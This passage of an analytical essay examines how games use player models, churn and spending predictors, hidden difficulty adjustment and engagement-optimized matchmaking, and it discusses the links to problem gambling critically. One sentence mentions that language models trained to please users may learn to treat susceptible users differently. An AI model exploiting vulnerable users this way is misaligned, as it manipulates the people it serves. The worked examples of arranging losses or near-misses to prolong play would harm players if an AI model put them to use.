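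The better evidence that this matters comes from outside games. *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* (Grewal, 2019) describes simulations that Eva Ascarza based on field data from a wireless provider and a membership organization. In both, targeting customers by lift, meaning how much an intervention would reduce their risk of leaving, lowered churn more than targeting them by risk alone. *Segment Discovery* (2024) found that the customers most likely to leave a company tended to react badly to its retention message. It estimated that messaging only the 6.5% of customers with the best expected response would give a retention rate 2.8% higher, in relative terms, than messaging everyone. Ascarza, Raghuram Iyengar and Martin Schleicher also ran a field experiment, described in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*. They concluded that retention campaigns often have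 the opposite of their intended effect, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why retention plans don't work*.

### How treatment can create a type

Once a system acts on its player model, it changes the data the model learns from. Suppose a player likes competitive and cooperative events equally and joins about half of those the game offers. In her first week the game offers five of each, and she happens to join three competitive events and two cooperative ones. The system classifies her as competitive and offers her ten competitive events the next week, and she joins five. Her record now contains eight competitive events and two cooperative ones, although her tastes haven't changed.

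Dividing by the number of offers helps, since she joined 8 of 15 competitive events (53%) and 2 of 5 cooperative ones (40%). But the cooperative rate is based on only five offers, and it won't become more accurate if the system has stopped offering her cooperative events. To correct the mistake, the system would have to keep offering some events at random, including ones it expects her to decline.

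Her tastes may also change. After a month of competition, she may be good at it and have lost touch with the people she used to cooperate with. The label would then be accurate, partly because the system acted on it. Bartle described something similar happening to whole games. Administrators can change the mix of players through design, for example by adding more ways to talk, and too many killers will drive the achievers away. An analyst who studied only the remaining players might conclude that the game had always appealed to people who like fighting.

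Churn predictors can have the reverse problem. If a gift persuades at-risk players to stay, the next version of the model learns from records in which players like them stayed. It then gives such players a low risk score, and the studio stops sending the gift that kept them. Withholding gifts from a randomly chosen group would reveal the error, but the studio would lose some of those players. Luo and colleagues count validated player modelling among the less established parts of AI for games, and these loops are one reason validation is hard.

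### Forecasting lifetime spending

A spending predictor is built in much the same way, except that the label is how much a player spends. *SHORE* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a player's first seven days to forecast revenue from that player over 60 days, a period chosen because spending in the game studied levelled off after about two months. The inputs include age, gender and region, as well as daily playing time, sessions and winnings. Few players have bought much by day 7, so training also includes forecasts of revenue at 15 and 30 days, which give the model more to learn from.

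Spending is hard to predict mainly because most players pay nothing and a few pay a great deal. Suppose 99 players spend nothing and one spends $1,000. A model that can't distinguish between them and is trained, as is standard, to minimize squared error will predict $10 for each. That is wrong for all 100, and if two of them had spent $1,000, the prediction would double to $20. Sun and colleagues instead have the model estimate whether a player will pass each of a series of spending levels, and they reduce the weight of very large errors. In live use, this cut prediction error by 48%. *Mobile Gamer Lifetime Value Prediction via Objective Decomposition and Reconstruction* (2025) describes a model that forecasts how many purchases a player will make at each price and then adds up the amounts, so three purchases at $1 and one at $20 make $23. Studios can use such forecasts to set advertising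 budgets and to decide which existing players should see which offers.

These models are used largely to find a very small group of players. Periáñez and colleagues cite an estimate that the top spenders, whom the industry calls whales, make up about 0.15% of players and a tenth of those who pay, yet account for half of the revenue from in-game purchases. In a game with a million players, 1,500 whales would bring in as much as the other 13,500 payers combined, so each would spend nine times as much on average. The estimate is at least nine years old and the share will vary between games, but Sun and colleagues also describe a small fraction of players who bring in a disproportionate share of revenue.

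### Loot boxes and problem gambling

Who these people are matters most when the purchase resembles a bet. In a large 2018 survey, *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, people with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. The two measures shared about 5% of their variation (η² = 0.054). The researchers note that this link is stronger than those previously observed between problem gambling and alcohol abuse, drug use or depression. When they compared only problem gamblers with people who had no gambling problem, the figure was 37.7%, although comparing the two ends of a scale tends to make an association look larger.

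Participants in that survey had chosen to take part in a study of loot boxes and knew its aims, which might have skewed the result. Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, therefore surveyed 1,172 players who did not know what the study was about. They found almost the same association (η² = 0.051). *Adolescents and loot boxes* reports a stronger association among older adolescents (η² = 0.120). Those who had bought loot boxes in the past month scored more than twice as high for gambling problems as those who had not.

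Reviews of this research also link loot box spending to gambling problems. *The role of microtransactions in Internet Gaming Disorder and Gambling Disorder* compares three studies, in all of which people without gambling problems spent less on loot boxes than people who were at risk or had a problem. *Loot box engagement*, a 2022 review, finds the same link and cites a meta-analysis by Garea and colleagues that also found it. However, every study in the 2022 review measured spending and gambling at a single point in time, and some samples contained too many people with gambling problems to represent players in general. The reviewers called for studies that follow people over time, which could show whether the spending or the gambling problem comes first.

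The association could arise in several ways. Loot boxes might lead people into problem gambling. People who already have a gambling problem might be drawn to loot boxes because they resemble gambling. Or these people might overspend on everything in games, not just loot boxes.

*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* offers evidence against the last of these. After the online game *Heroes of the Storm* removed its loot boxes, problem gamblers spent less in the game, and spending fell more among those with more severe problems. If problem gamblers overspent on everything, they should have moved their money to other items. But the result was not statistically significant in some analyses, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes in the game or its players caused the drop.

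A third factor might also explain both behaviours. *Loot Boxes, Gambling, and Problem Gambling Among Young People* adjusted for other forms of gambling, impulsivity and social background, and the odds of problem gambling were still 4.4 times as high among loot box buyers as among non-buyers. If 2% of non-buyers had a gambling problem, about 8% of buyers would. However, a 2024 analysis of 1,495 loot box buyers, *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 2*, suggests that problem gaming and mistaken beliefs about gambling may account for the link. This result is hard to interpret because such beliefs may be part of a gambling problem, and adjusting for them could then hide a real connection.

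The evidence therefore supports an association between problem gambling and loot box spending, but it doesn't show whether loot boxes create gambling problems. Whatever the cause, a spending predictor will tend to rank problem gamblers highly as long as they spend more.

### Susceptible players without a label

Suppose a game has 10,000 paying players, of whom 500 have a gambling problem. A model trained only on past purchases selects a top tier of players likely to spend the most. If this tier includes 20% of the problem gamblers and 4% of everyone else, it contains 100 problem gamblers and 380 other people. Problem gamblers then make up 21% of the top tier, compared with 5% of all paying players, even though the data don't record gambling problems and the studio didn't try to identify them. This can happen if patterns that tend to come before spending, such as several purchases within a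 few minutes, are also more common among people who struggle to stop.

Targeting players by how much a loot box promotion raises their spending could make this worse. Some players spend more because they want the item and have money to spare, and others because they find the promotion hard to resist. The model can't separate the two groups when their records look alike. A related worry is that language models trained to please their users may learn to treat susceptible users differently.

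A studio could reply that many high spenders are content and can afford their hobby. People spend large sums on golf or concert tickets without anyone calling them vulnerable, and in the example above, 380 of the 480 people in the top tier have no gambling problem. The 2024 analysis partly supports this reply. Distress and wellbeing both predicted whether people engaged with loot boxes, but among those who did, neither was correlated with how much they spent.

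This is a good argument against treating high spending as proof of harm, but a weaker defence of the targeting. The other 100 people receive the same promotions as the 380, and a survey of distress doesn't show whether a particular buyer can pay her rent. To tell the groups apart, the studio would need information that purchase logs lack, which it could get, for instance, by asking big spenders whether they regret their spending. A system rewarded only for revenue would use the answers only if they helped predict the next purchase.

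## Adjusting difficulty to keep people playing

A system with a reward and a player model also needs something it can change, and in a single-player game difficulty is an obvious candidate. Dynamic difficulty adjustment automatically changes a game's difficulty in response to how a person plays. Its early advocates wanted to keep the challenge close to the player's skill. Some later systems adjust difficulty to keep the person playing, which can require the opposite change from the one that would match their skill.

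### Keeping challenge near skill

Much of the work on difficulty adjustment starts from flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's name for complete absorption in an activity. People get anxious when a challenge is far above their skill and bored when it is far below, and flow happens in between. In 2005 the game researcher Robin Hunicke argued for software that keeps players in this range. Her system, Hamlet, ran on the engine of the shooter *Half-Life*, predicted when a player was about to run short of supplies and adjusted the game to prevent it. In *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames* (2020), Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga credit Hunicke with observing that such adjustments can improve play without sophisticated AI.

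They also describe a simple version of the method. The designers choose a few measures of performance, record what well-matched players achieve, and divide each new player's results by that standard. Suppose people who enjoyed a test version had usually defeated 20 enemies after three minutes. A player who has defeated 14 by then scores 0.7. If the designers accept scores from 0.8 to 1.2, the game is too hard for her, and the software might weaken the next enemies or make one drop a health potion.

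A program can also aim directly for a close result, as the board game programs in *Minibal* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) do. The first version aimed for a final score as near to zero as possible, and it lost far too often. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave then made the program choose the narrowest win it could find, or a narrow loss only when it found no win. Across seven board games, one variant produced average results close to perfect balance. That variant's objective doesn't depend on how long the opponent keeps playing.

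It is less clear that balance makes games better. *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design* (Guo, Thawonmas and Ren, 2024) reviews the literature and finds mixed effects on players' experience. It criticizes the field for an unhealthy reliance on flow theory and proposes a design process based on goals. The criticism is worth taking seriously, partly because people don't always want a challenge that matches their skill. Someone who plays to unwind after work may prefer an easy game. According to mobilegamer.biz's *How King defines a ‘good’ Candy Crush Saga level*, Jan Wedekind of King, the game's developer, urged designers to disentangle difficulty from fun.

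### Maximizing rounds instead

A system that reacts to frustration can detect that a level should be easier, but not how much easier. In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017) tried to solve this problem at the publisher Electronic Arts (EA) by having the system maximize the total number of rounds a person plays over the whole game.

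Their model is a graph in which each point is a level and an attempt number, such as the third attempt at level 40. From there, a player can win and move to her first attempt at level 41, lose and move to her fourth attempt at level 40, or quit for good. Xue and colleagues estimated the chances of quitting at each point from the records of past players, and counted seven days without play as quitting. If R(k, t) is the number of rounds they expect from attempt t at level k onwards, then

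R(k, t) = 1 + w(1 − a) × R(k + 1, 1) + (1 − w)(1 − b) × R(k, t + 1)

Here w is the chance of winning, a is the chance of quitting after a win, and b is the chance of quitting after a loss. The 1 counts the current round, the next term counts the rounds that follow a win, and the last term counts the rounds that follow a loss.

The system chooses w within the level's limits. Since R(k, t) is linear in w, the best choice is always at one of those limits. If (1 − a) × R(k + 1, 1) is greater than (1 − b) × R(k, t + 1), the player should get the easiest version of the level, and if it is smaller, the hardest. The program starts at the end of the game, where finishing counts as zero further rounds, and works backwards to find the best choice at every earlier point.

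This calculation does not include the player's skill or enjoyment. Xue and colleagues chose rounds partly because they are easy to count and tend to rise and fall with other measures of engagement. They also wanted to stop the system from rushing players to the end by making everything easy. Rewarding rounds prevents this because a player who has to repeat levels plays more rounds before finishing than one who wins every level on the first attempt. But it also gives the system a higher reward for some of the player's failures.

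### When the reward favours losing

Suppose a player has a 5% chance of quitting after a win and a 20% chance of quitting after a loss, and that reaching the next level is worth N further rounds. If her chance of winning is w on every attempt, the expected number of rounds, E, satisfies

E = 1 + 0.95wN + 0.8(1 − w)E

and therefore

E = (1 + 0.95wN) / (0.2 + 0.8w)

The table compares a player with plenty of content left (N = 10) with one who has nearly run out (N = 3).

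| Chance of winning each attempt | Expected rounds if N = 10 | Expected rounds if N = 3 | Chance of ever beating the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0% |
| 15% | 7.6 | 4.5 | 47% |
| 50% | 9.6 | 4.0 | 83% |
| 75% | 10.2 | 3.9 | 94% |
| 100% | 10.5 | 3.85 | 100% |

When N is 10, the system does best by letting her win, but when N is 3, it does best by making her lose until she gives up. The best strategy changes at about N = 4.2. The same reward therefore leads the system to help players when much of the game remains and to hold them back when little remains.

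No real level offers certain wins or losses, but the 15% and 75% rows match the hardest and easiest starting boards that Xue and colleagues found for one level of an EA game. For the player with N = 3, switching from the easiest board to the hardest adds about half a round of play on average and halves her chance of ever beating the level. On the game's final level, where a win leads to no further rounds, the formula always favours the hardest board. A studio can delay this by adding levels, and most players quit long before the end.

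If players tolerate a few losses but not many, the system can earn more reward by making them lose a few times before they win. Suppose that 5% of players quit after each of their first three losses on a level, that half quit after any later loss, and that N is 10. An immediate win gives 10.5 expected rounds, while three losses followed by a win give about 11.9. The best policy for this reward is therefore to arrange three losses and then a win, which the player would probably credit to her own persistence.

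These quitting rates are invented, and Xue and colleagues don't report how often their system chose hard boards. They do say that game designers used its recommendations to make some levels easier for everyone.

### The test in a live game

EA used the system in a mobile puzzle game with more than 200 levels, in which players swap pieces to line up three or more of the same colour. Each round begins with one of 100 boards, which are easier when many matching pieces are close together. The control group received random boards, while the treatment group received boards with win rates close to the calculated optimum.

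Over three phases of the experiment, the treatment group played 4.4% to 7.9% more rounds and spent 4.4% to 9.0% more minutes playing, depending on the phase and the type of phone. The researchers' headline figure of up to 9% more engagement refers to minutes played. In-game purchases did not differ significantly between the groups. Xue and colleagues suggest that the system mostly retained people who were close to quitting, and that such people are less likely to spend money.

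In the experiment, the system increased the number of rounds people played, as it was built to do. But Xue and colleagues didn't ask players whether they enjoyed the additional rounds. The totals also don't separate any rounds people played only because they kept losing from rounds played by beginners who would otherwise have quit.

### Easier boards for players who were drifting away

A later experiment tested only the helpful half of this strategy. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) studied a similar puzzle game whose makers changed the gameplay itself, as Runge and colleagues had recommended after the Wooga trial. The experiment covered about 330,000 players who had passed level 20 but had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week.

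The company randomly chose some of these players to receive easier boards, on which pieces of the same colour were more likely to lie together. The less a player had played in the previous seven days, the easier their boards became. Everyone else kept the usual difficulty. The differences appeared on the first day.

| Outcome | Usual boards | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
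| Rounds played that day | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| New levels passed that day | 0.78 | 1.53 |
| Returned the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Returned within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |

Over the next 30 days, players in the easier group played about ten more rounds and were active on about one more day, a roughly 20% increase in engagement.

The company had expected an easier game to reduce sales, since players can buy "extras" that make a level easier. Players with easier boards were indeed less likely to use extras in any given round, but they played more rounds and spent more at the game's "gates". A gate makes players wait five days after every twentieth level, starting at level 40, unless they pay about $1. Among players stopped at a gate, those with easier boards were about 18% more likely to spend money there in a given round. Ascarza and colleagues attribute this to momentum, meaning that people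 who have been making progress want to continue. They estimate that the easier boards raised revenue by $0.07 or $0.08 per player over the 30 days, about four-fifths of it from purchases. Mobilegamer.biz reports similar reasoning among staff at King, one of whom compared players saved from quitting to compound interest, because they may start spending on later levels.

Play and spending increased most among different groups of players. Players who had been stuck on a level for longer than average increased their play more than others did, but for the most part their spending rose no more than average. Players who had bought something early in the game increased their play about as much as everyone else but brought in more than twice as much additional revenue. If the company could help only some players, a system rewarded for rounds played would tend to choose those who were stuck, while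 one rewarded for revenue would tend to choose past buyers.

This is good evidence that easier levels can bring back people who are losing interest, and many of them were probably glad to get past a level that had blocked them. However, the experiment measured play and spending, not enjoyment. It also didn't test making the game harder, or changing it for people who already play a lot.

The company's rule also withdraws help once it has worked. Suppose a player who played three rounds last week gets the easiest boards, enjoys them and plays 25 rounds this week. She will soon return to the usual boards, where she will probably win less often without knowing why. Ascarza and colleagues leave open how people behave when the normal difficulty returns, and whether the easier boards keep them from improving.

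### Treating less play as a warning

*Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (Mi and Gao, 2025) proposes a method for detecting a decline in play while someone is still working on a challenge. The software records how long the person plays in each fixed period. If that time keeps falling during one challenge, the software treats the challenge as too hard and eases it. If the average playing time per period keeps falling from one challenge to the next, it treats the game as too easy and makes it harder. To ease a challenge in a role-playing game, it might lower the enemies' chance of landing a hit and raise that of the player's computer-controlled teammates.

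To test the method, Mi and Gao had 100 people aged 19 to 29 play games in seven genres over six weeks. Each person tried a version without adjustment, a version that changed only the overall skill of the computer-controlled characters, and the full system. On average, people played longest and scored highest on an engagement questionnaire with the full system. The main significance tests appear to compare the seven genre averages, not the 100 individuals, so they give little idea of how many players benefited.

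A bigger problem is that people also play less for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Mi and Gao mention lack of free time, the cost of playing and friends who quit. If a student plays less each evening because her exams are approaching, the software can't distinguish her from someone who is stuck, so it will make the game easier for her too.

### Near-misses

Difficulty systems affect how narrowly players lose as well as how often. When a *Candy Crush Saga* player runs out of moves just short of the goal, the game shows her how little she still needed. If she was further away, it shows only that she is out of moves. Gambling researchers call an outcome just short of a win a near-miss, and several studies of slot machines have found that near-misses make people want to keep playing.

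*The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth* (Larche, Musielak and Dixon, 2016) looked for the same effect in 57 students who knew the game. Each student played for about half an hour, on levels somewhat below their personal best so that they would probably have wins, near-misses and ordinary losses. After every round, they rated their frustration and urge to keep playing. Near-misses were more frustrating than ordinary losses (p = 0.04) and produced a greater urge to continue (p = 0.05).

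The result for urge is fragile because it only just reached the usual threshold for significance, and near-misses did not differ significantly from wins. Larche and colleagues suggest that near-misses may lead people to play longer than they intended, but they measured people's urge to continue, not whether they kept playing. In the first experiment of *Reinforcing Small Wins and Frustrating Near-Misses*, near-misses on scratch cards frustrated gamblers without increasing their urge to continue, though this may be because the researchers asked about the urge only after people had finished their cards.

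Data from real play suggest that losing generally makes people stop. In the game Ascarza and colleagues studied, players were 14% more likely to take a break of at least ten minutes after failing a level than after passing one for the first time. That comparison doesn't separate near-misses from other failures, so near-misses could still be an exception.

If they are, an engagement system could learn to produce them even if nobody on the team had heard of the effect. In the worked example, suppose players quit after 12% of near-misses and 20% of ordinary losses. A player given only near-misses would then play 8.3 rounds on average instead of 5. Holding a player back would increase expected play whenever the next level was worth fewer than 7.7 further rounds, up from 4.2 before. The 2017 EA model couldn't learn this because it distinguished losses only by level and attempt number, but a model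 that also recorded the margin of defeat could.

### Hidden help and false confidence

Designers usually try to hide difficulty adjustment. Xue and colleagues rejected the simple option of lowering a level's goal because players would notice the change when they tried again and feel less proud of winning. Sepulveda and colleagues recommend making changes when players can't see them, such as after a character dies or between scenes. Mi and Gao advise against altering the fixed attributes of the player's character, because these are generally visible.

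EA has also patented hidden adjustment. *Realtime dynamic modification and optimization of gameplay parameters* (Aghdaie, Kolen et al., 2022) describes methods that use a prediction of how long someone will play and that players may not be able to detect. A patent doesn't show that a company uses the technology. *EA patents Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment system in games* (Tyson, 2021) says that after an earlier report on EA's patenting of such a system, the company said the uses described were only examples. EA added that it did not use the technology in online multiplayer matches in its *FIFA*, *Madden* and *NHL* games, where the question of whether it did so had led to lawsuits. In multiplayer games, a company can also change the challenge by choosing a different opponent.

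Hidden help can make players overestimate their ability. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Impact on Players' Confidence* reports an experiment with three games, which tested logic, movement and perception. Players bet on whether they would succeed, and the game either set the difficulty at random or adapted it to them. The bets showed that adaptive difficulty can make players highly overconfident. The researchers suggest that this confidence may be part of why players enjoy adaptive games.

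In the field experiment, players with easier boards won 51% of their rounds on the first day, compared with 37% for the control group. A player with easier boards who judged her skill by her results would overestimate her chance of winning on ordinary boards by about 14 percentage points.

When a game chooses puzzle boards based on how likely a player is to quit, the bias doesn't average out, so she can't allow for it by looking at her results over many rounds, as she can with ordinary luck. A developer who replied that puzzle boards have always involved luck, and that nobody promised players equally difficult ones, would be overlooking this difference.

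Secretly making a puzzle easier seems to do little harm to a player who is stuck and wants to see the next level. She makes progress, has less need to buy extras, and will rarely be hurt by overestimating her skill at matching coloured pieces. The error matters more if she plays to improve, or if she pays for another attempt because she thinks she is close to winning. Because the adjustment is secret, she also can't tell whether the system is helping her or holding her back.

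A studio could measure how much it gains from secrecy by openly offering easier boards to one group of players and giving another group the same boards without telling them. If both groups kept playing for equally long, the studio would have little reason to hide the help. If the uninformed group kept playing for much longer, some of the extra play would depend on players not knowing about the help.

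## Choosing opponents and adding computer-controlled players

In a game against other people, the difficulty of a match depends largely on who else is in it. Companies can therefore adjust difficulty through matchmaking, the automatic choice of who plays with or against whom. But when two people play each other, making the match easier for one makes it harder for the other. Computer-controlled opponents, or bots, avoid this problem because they can lose any number of matches without quitting.

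### Matching players of similar skill

Most matchmaking systems aim for even matches, so they need an estimate of each player's skill. In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, every player has a strength r, and the chance that player i beats player j is

rᵢ / (rᵢ + rⱼ)

A player with a strength of 3 therefore beats a player with a strength of 1 in 75% of matches. The Elo system, used in chess, updates ratings after every match and changes them most after surprising results.

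Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) describes how the shooter series *Call of Duty* uses player skill to form matches. After each match, the software adjusts each player's rating by comparing their performance with everyone else's. Every five seconds, it tries to form new matches from the waiting players. It gives the most weight to connection quality, then to waiting time, and it accepts larger skill differences the longer someone waits. Once it has a group, it looks for the split into two teams with the smallest difference in total skill.

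Evenly matched games still produce losing streaks. If players have a 50% chance of winning each game, about 3% of them will lose all of their next five. If losing streaks make people quit, matching players evenly may not keep the most players.

### Pairing players to minimize departures

*EOMM*, short for "engagement optimized matchmaking" (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017), proposed choosing opponents to keep people playing. The researchers, several of whom worked at EA, started with records from a popular one-on-one EA game and counted how many players stopped playing for at least seven days after a match.

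| Last three results, most recent last | Share who then stopped |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win; draw, loss, win; loss, draw, win; or three draws | 2.6–2.7% |
| Three wins | 3.7% |
| Draw, loss, loss; loss, win, loss; or loss, draw, loss | 4.6–4.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Three losses | 5.1% |

Players who had just lost were the most likely to leave. But players who had just won after a loss left less often than those who kept winning.

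The system treats the waiting players as points and links every two of them. Each link's weight is the expected number of departures if those two play each other. To calculate it, the system estimates the chance of each result from the players' skill, predicts how likely each player is to leave after that result, and averages over the results. An algorithm then finds the set of pairs that includes everyone and has the lowest total weight. Ten players can form 945 sets of pairs, but the algorithm doesn't have to check them all.

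Suppose Cara has lost her last two matches and Dan has won his last two. If Cara wins, the table gives her a 2.7% chance of leaving and Dan a 4.9% chance, or 7.6 departures per 100 such matches. If Dan wins, Cara's chance is 5.1% and his is 3.7%, or 8.8 departures. Ignoring draws, the weight of the link between them is 8.2 if they are equally good, 7.8 if Cara wins 80% of the time and 8.6 if Dan does. The system therefore tends to find Cara an opponent she can beat and Dan one who will beat him. This pattern follows from the churn figures, without anyone having to write a rule that ends winning streaks.

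Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues also worked out when even matches would be best, assuming that a player's decision to leave depended only on the next result. If a win and a loss together caused more departures than two draws, a system should aim for draws by making even matches. If a win and a loss together caused fewer departures, even matches would be the worst choice. In this game, about a fifth of matches were draws however unequal the players were, so even matches didn't produce more draws.

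The researchers tested the system in a simulation based on 36.9 million matches between 1.68 million players. Each round, they drew a pool of players with realistic records, paired them, simulated the results and counted how many would play again within eight hours. With 500 players in the pool, an average of 261.2 played again under the new system, 259.2 under skill-based matching and 259.7 under random pairing. Even under a version designed to lose as many players as possible, 258.2 played again. With 100 players in the pool, slightly more played again under skill-based matching than under the new system.

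Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues argue that these small differences compound. They estimate an average advantage over skill-based matching of 0.7% per round, which would grow to 15% over 20 rounds if the advantage stayed the same as the player pool changed. But their simulation used the system's own churn model to decide which players left, so it couldn't reveal mistakes in that model.

The researchers note that a company could replace retention with another objective, such as playing time or spending. The simulation doesn't show that EA used the system in a released game.

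### Planning several matches ahead

A system that optimizes only for the next match doesn't account for how a loss affects the match after it. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei model the whole sequence of matches in *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*. In the simplest version of their model, players are either strong or weak, strong players always beat weak ones, and players of equal skill each win half the time. Everyone quits after two losses in a row, so a player who has just lost is at risk of quitting. The goal is to maximize the number of active players, added up over all future rounds.

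Their best policy pairs as many at-risk strong players as possible with weak players who are not at risk. The strong player wins and is no longer at risk, and the weak player can lose once without quitting.

For example, suppose there are two strong players and two weak ones, and only one of the four, a strong player, has just lost. If the system pairs equals, that player has a 50% chance of losing again and quitting, so the game loses 0.5 players on average this round. If it pairs each strong player with a weak one, the game loses nobody this round, but both weak players lose and will quit if they lose again.

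Whether this is worth doing depends on later rounds. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei calculate that under equal-skill matching, a player who is not at risk gets through another five matches on average before quitting, and an at-risk player gets through another three. The table applies these figures to the four players, assuming they join a larger pool after this round and always get equally skilled opponents there.

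| | Equal-skill pairing this round | Cross-skill pairing this round |
|---|---|---|
| Expected departures this round | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weak players at risk afterwards | 1 | 2 |
| Matches the strong pair get through before quitting | 8 | 12 |
| Matches the weak pair get through before quitting | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 18 | 20 |

Cross-skill pairing gives a better total, but if the system used it again in the next round, both weak players would lose and quit. To avoid this, the best policy usually pairs at-risk weak players with each other, but makes exceptions when there are very many of them.

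The researchers then fitted a more realistic model, with more skill levels and less predictable quitting, to data from the chess site Lichess. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026) reports that the analysis covered 5.4 million matches and that the best policy raised engagement by 4% to 6% over skill-based matching. Under certain theoretical conditions, the gain reached 50%. The researchers calculated these gains from a model and did not change any Lichess player's opponents.

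When Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei varied the mix of players at the start, the gain ranged from 3.2% to 6.9%. Random pairing did worse than skill-based matching every time, unlike in the EA simulation. Planning further ahead added little, since a policy that looked only one match ahead and broke ties between pairings well was never more than 0.3 percentage points behind the best. A company could therefore get most of the benefit from a good churn predictor, without a system that plans further ahead.

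They also prove that the total benefit of the best policy is finite, whereas in the EOMM paper's calculation the advantage grows with every round.

### Who bears the cost

In the four-player case, the strong players play four more matches and the weak players play two fewer. Reporting an 11% rise in engagement would be accurate but would omit that the two weak players were now likely to quit sooner.

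In Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei's model, when there are enough at-risk strong players to match with every weak player who is not at risk, adding one such weak player to the pool raises total engagement by nine matches under the policy, compared with five under equal-skill matching. The added player first loses to a strong player and then faces another weak player who has just lost. Half the time she quits, and otherwise the cycle starts again. She plays only three matches on average, down from five under equal-skill matching. The other six are extra matches for the strong players who beat her.

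Xiao Lei, one of the researchers, says in the INFORMS release that such policies can extend participation without sacrificing overall balance. This is hard to reconcile with the simple model, where the match that keeps a strong player from quitting is one the weak player can't win. In a game with many skill levels, most players would sometimes face an easy opponent and sometimes be one. The weakest players would only be easy opponents, since they have nobody to beat.

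A larger pool of players shortens waits and makes it easier to find a suitable opponent, so a company could argue that everyone benefits. This is true when a game has trouble filling its matches, but a popular game gains little from a larger pool, and the weak players still bear the burden of a benefit that everyone shares.

Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei similarly find that selling advantages, such as better weapons, can raise engagement when most players are weak, because it changes the mix of skill in the player pool. This challenges the usual view that such sales raise revenue but worsen players' experience. But the result concerns total engagement, and a player who doesn't pay may still face opponents who have bought an advantage over her.

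Matchmaking systems can reduce losing streaks without choosing which players should have them. *Skill-Based Matchmaking for Competitive Games* (Yuksel, 2024) describes an algorithm that matches people by skill but makes long runs of wins or losses less likely.

### Evidence from live games

*Match experiences affect interest* analysed how opponents affect churn in the competitive game *Everybody's Marble*, using 42 days of logs that covered about six million matches and more than 262,000 players. Players were more likely to leave after facing much stronger opponents. Weaker opponents reduced churn more than evenly matched ones did, although frequent wins could increase it, and the effect of consecutive losses depended on the player's level. These results support the idea that even matches don't always keep the most players. But nobody assigned opponents at random, and a company can't give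 every player a weaker human opponent.

In one of its randomized tests, in early 2024, Activision loosened the limits on skill differences for half of the North American players of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*. Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024) reports that the company did not tell these players. After a month, Activision divided players into ten equal groups by skill. Compared with the control group, fewer players returned within 14 days in every group except the most skilled, where more did. The chance of quitting mid-match rose for 80% of players, and lopsided matches became more common for everyone.

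An earlier test protected the weakest 25% of players and loosened matching for the rest. Player numbers and hours played still fell within two weeks. Activision expects such declines to build up, because when the weakest players leave, the next-weakest take their place and start to lose more matches. This prediction is plausible, but it goes beyond what the tests measured.

Activision also tried stricter skill matching. Quitting fell for 90% of players and weaker players performed better, but highly skilled players had a worse experience, and the company decided against the change. A system rewarded only for reducing the average quit rate might well have adopted it. Activision says it wanted a balance between groups, which meant judging how much each group's experience should count. Some players, including less skilled ones, are therefore worse off under its current settings than they would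 be under stricter matching.

Players who dislike skill matching might prefer a separate mode without it. Activision's *Call of Duty Matchmaking Intel* (2024) says the company considered one, but that its tests suggested players of low and medium skill would rarely join. Highly skilled players would then mostly face each other, which many of them would have hoped to avoid.

Activision published these results to defend its own practice, and it shows the sizes of the effects mostly in charts. It says it has no direct measure of fun, so it relies on return and quit rates, among other signs, and reports that players who quit more say in surveys that they have less fun. Still, the main result is better evidence than a simulation because it comes from a randomized test in a real game. The test shows that generally looser matching lowers the return rate at almost every skill level, although Activision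 concedes that the effect may look small. It doesn't show what would happen if a system created uneven matches selectively, to give wins to players who would otherwise leave.

The Chinese company NetEase has tested a system that uses reinforcement learning to form teams, with predicted engagement as the reward. *EnMatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-week test in an online basketball game with teams of three and in 15-a-side battles in a role-playing game. The test compared the system with others, including two that aimed for fair matches.

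| Matches played in two weeks | Better of the two fair systems | EnMatch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball game | 197,862 | 222,880 | 13% |
| Role-playing game | 50,795 | 59,097 | 16% |

At least one company has used engagement-driven matchmaking on real players, and those players played more. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error and did not ask whether players enjoyed the matches more. Part of the gain may also have a benign explanation. In an earlier comparison of 3-against-3 matches, winning teams that mixed one highly ranked player with two lower-ranked ones exchanged 19% more chat messages than winning teams of equals, and gave each other more approving votes. EnMatch allows such mixtures, although its designers can prevent it from combining players whose ranks are too far apart.

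### Opponents that never quit

Bots can give weak players wins that matchmaking can't, since somebody has to lose every match between people. They can also replace the weak players whom an engagement-driven system would otherwise match against strong players to keep the strong ones from quitting. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei find that better matchmaking in turn reduces the need for bots, by 3% in their Lichess analysis.

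*PUBG: Battlegrounds*, a shooting game in which dozens of players fight until one person or team is left, added bots to its public matches in 2020. Newcomers were leaving because experienced players kept eliminating them early. GamesRadar's *PUBG adds bots to help new players not just die immediately* reports that higher-ranked players would meet fewer bots and a planned competitive mode would have none.

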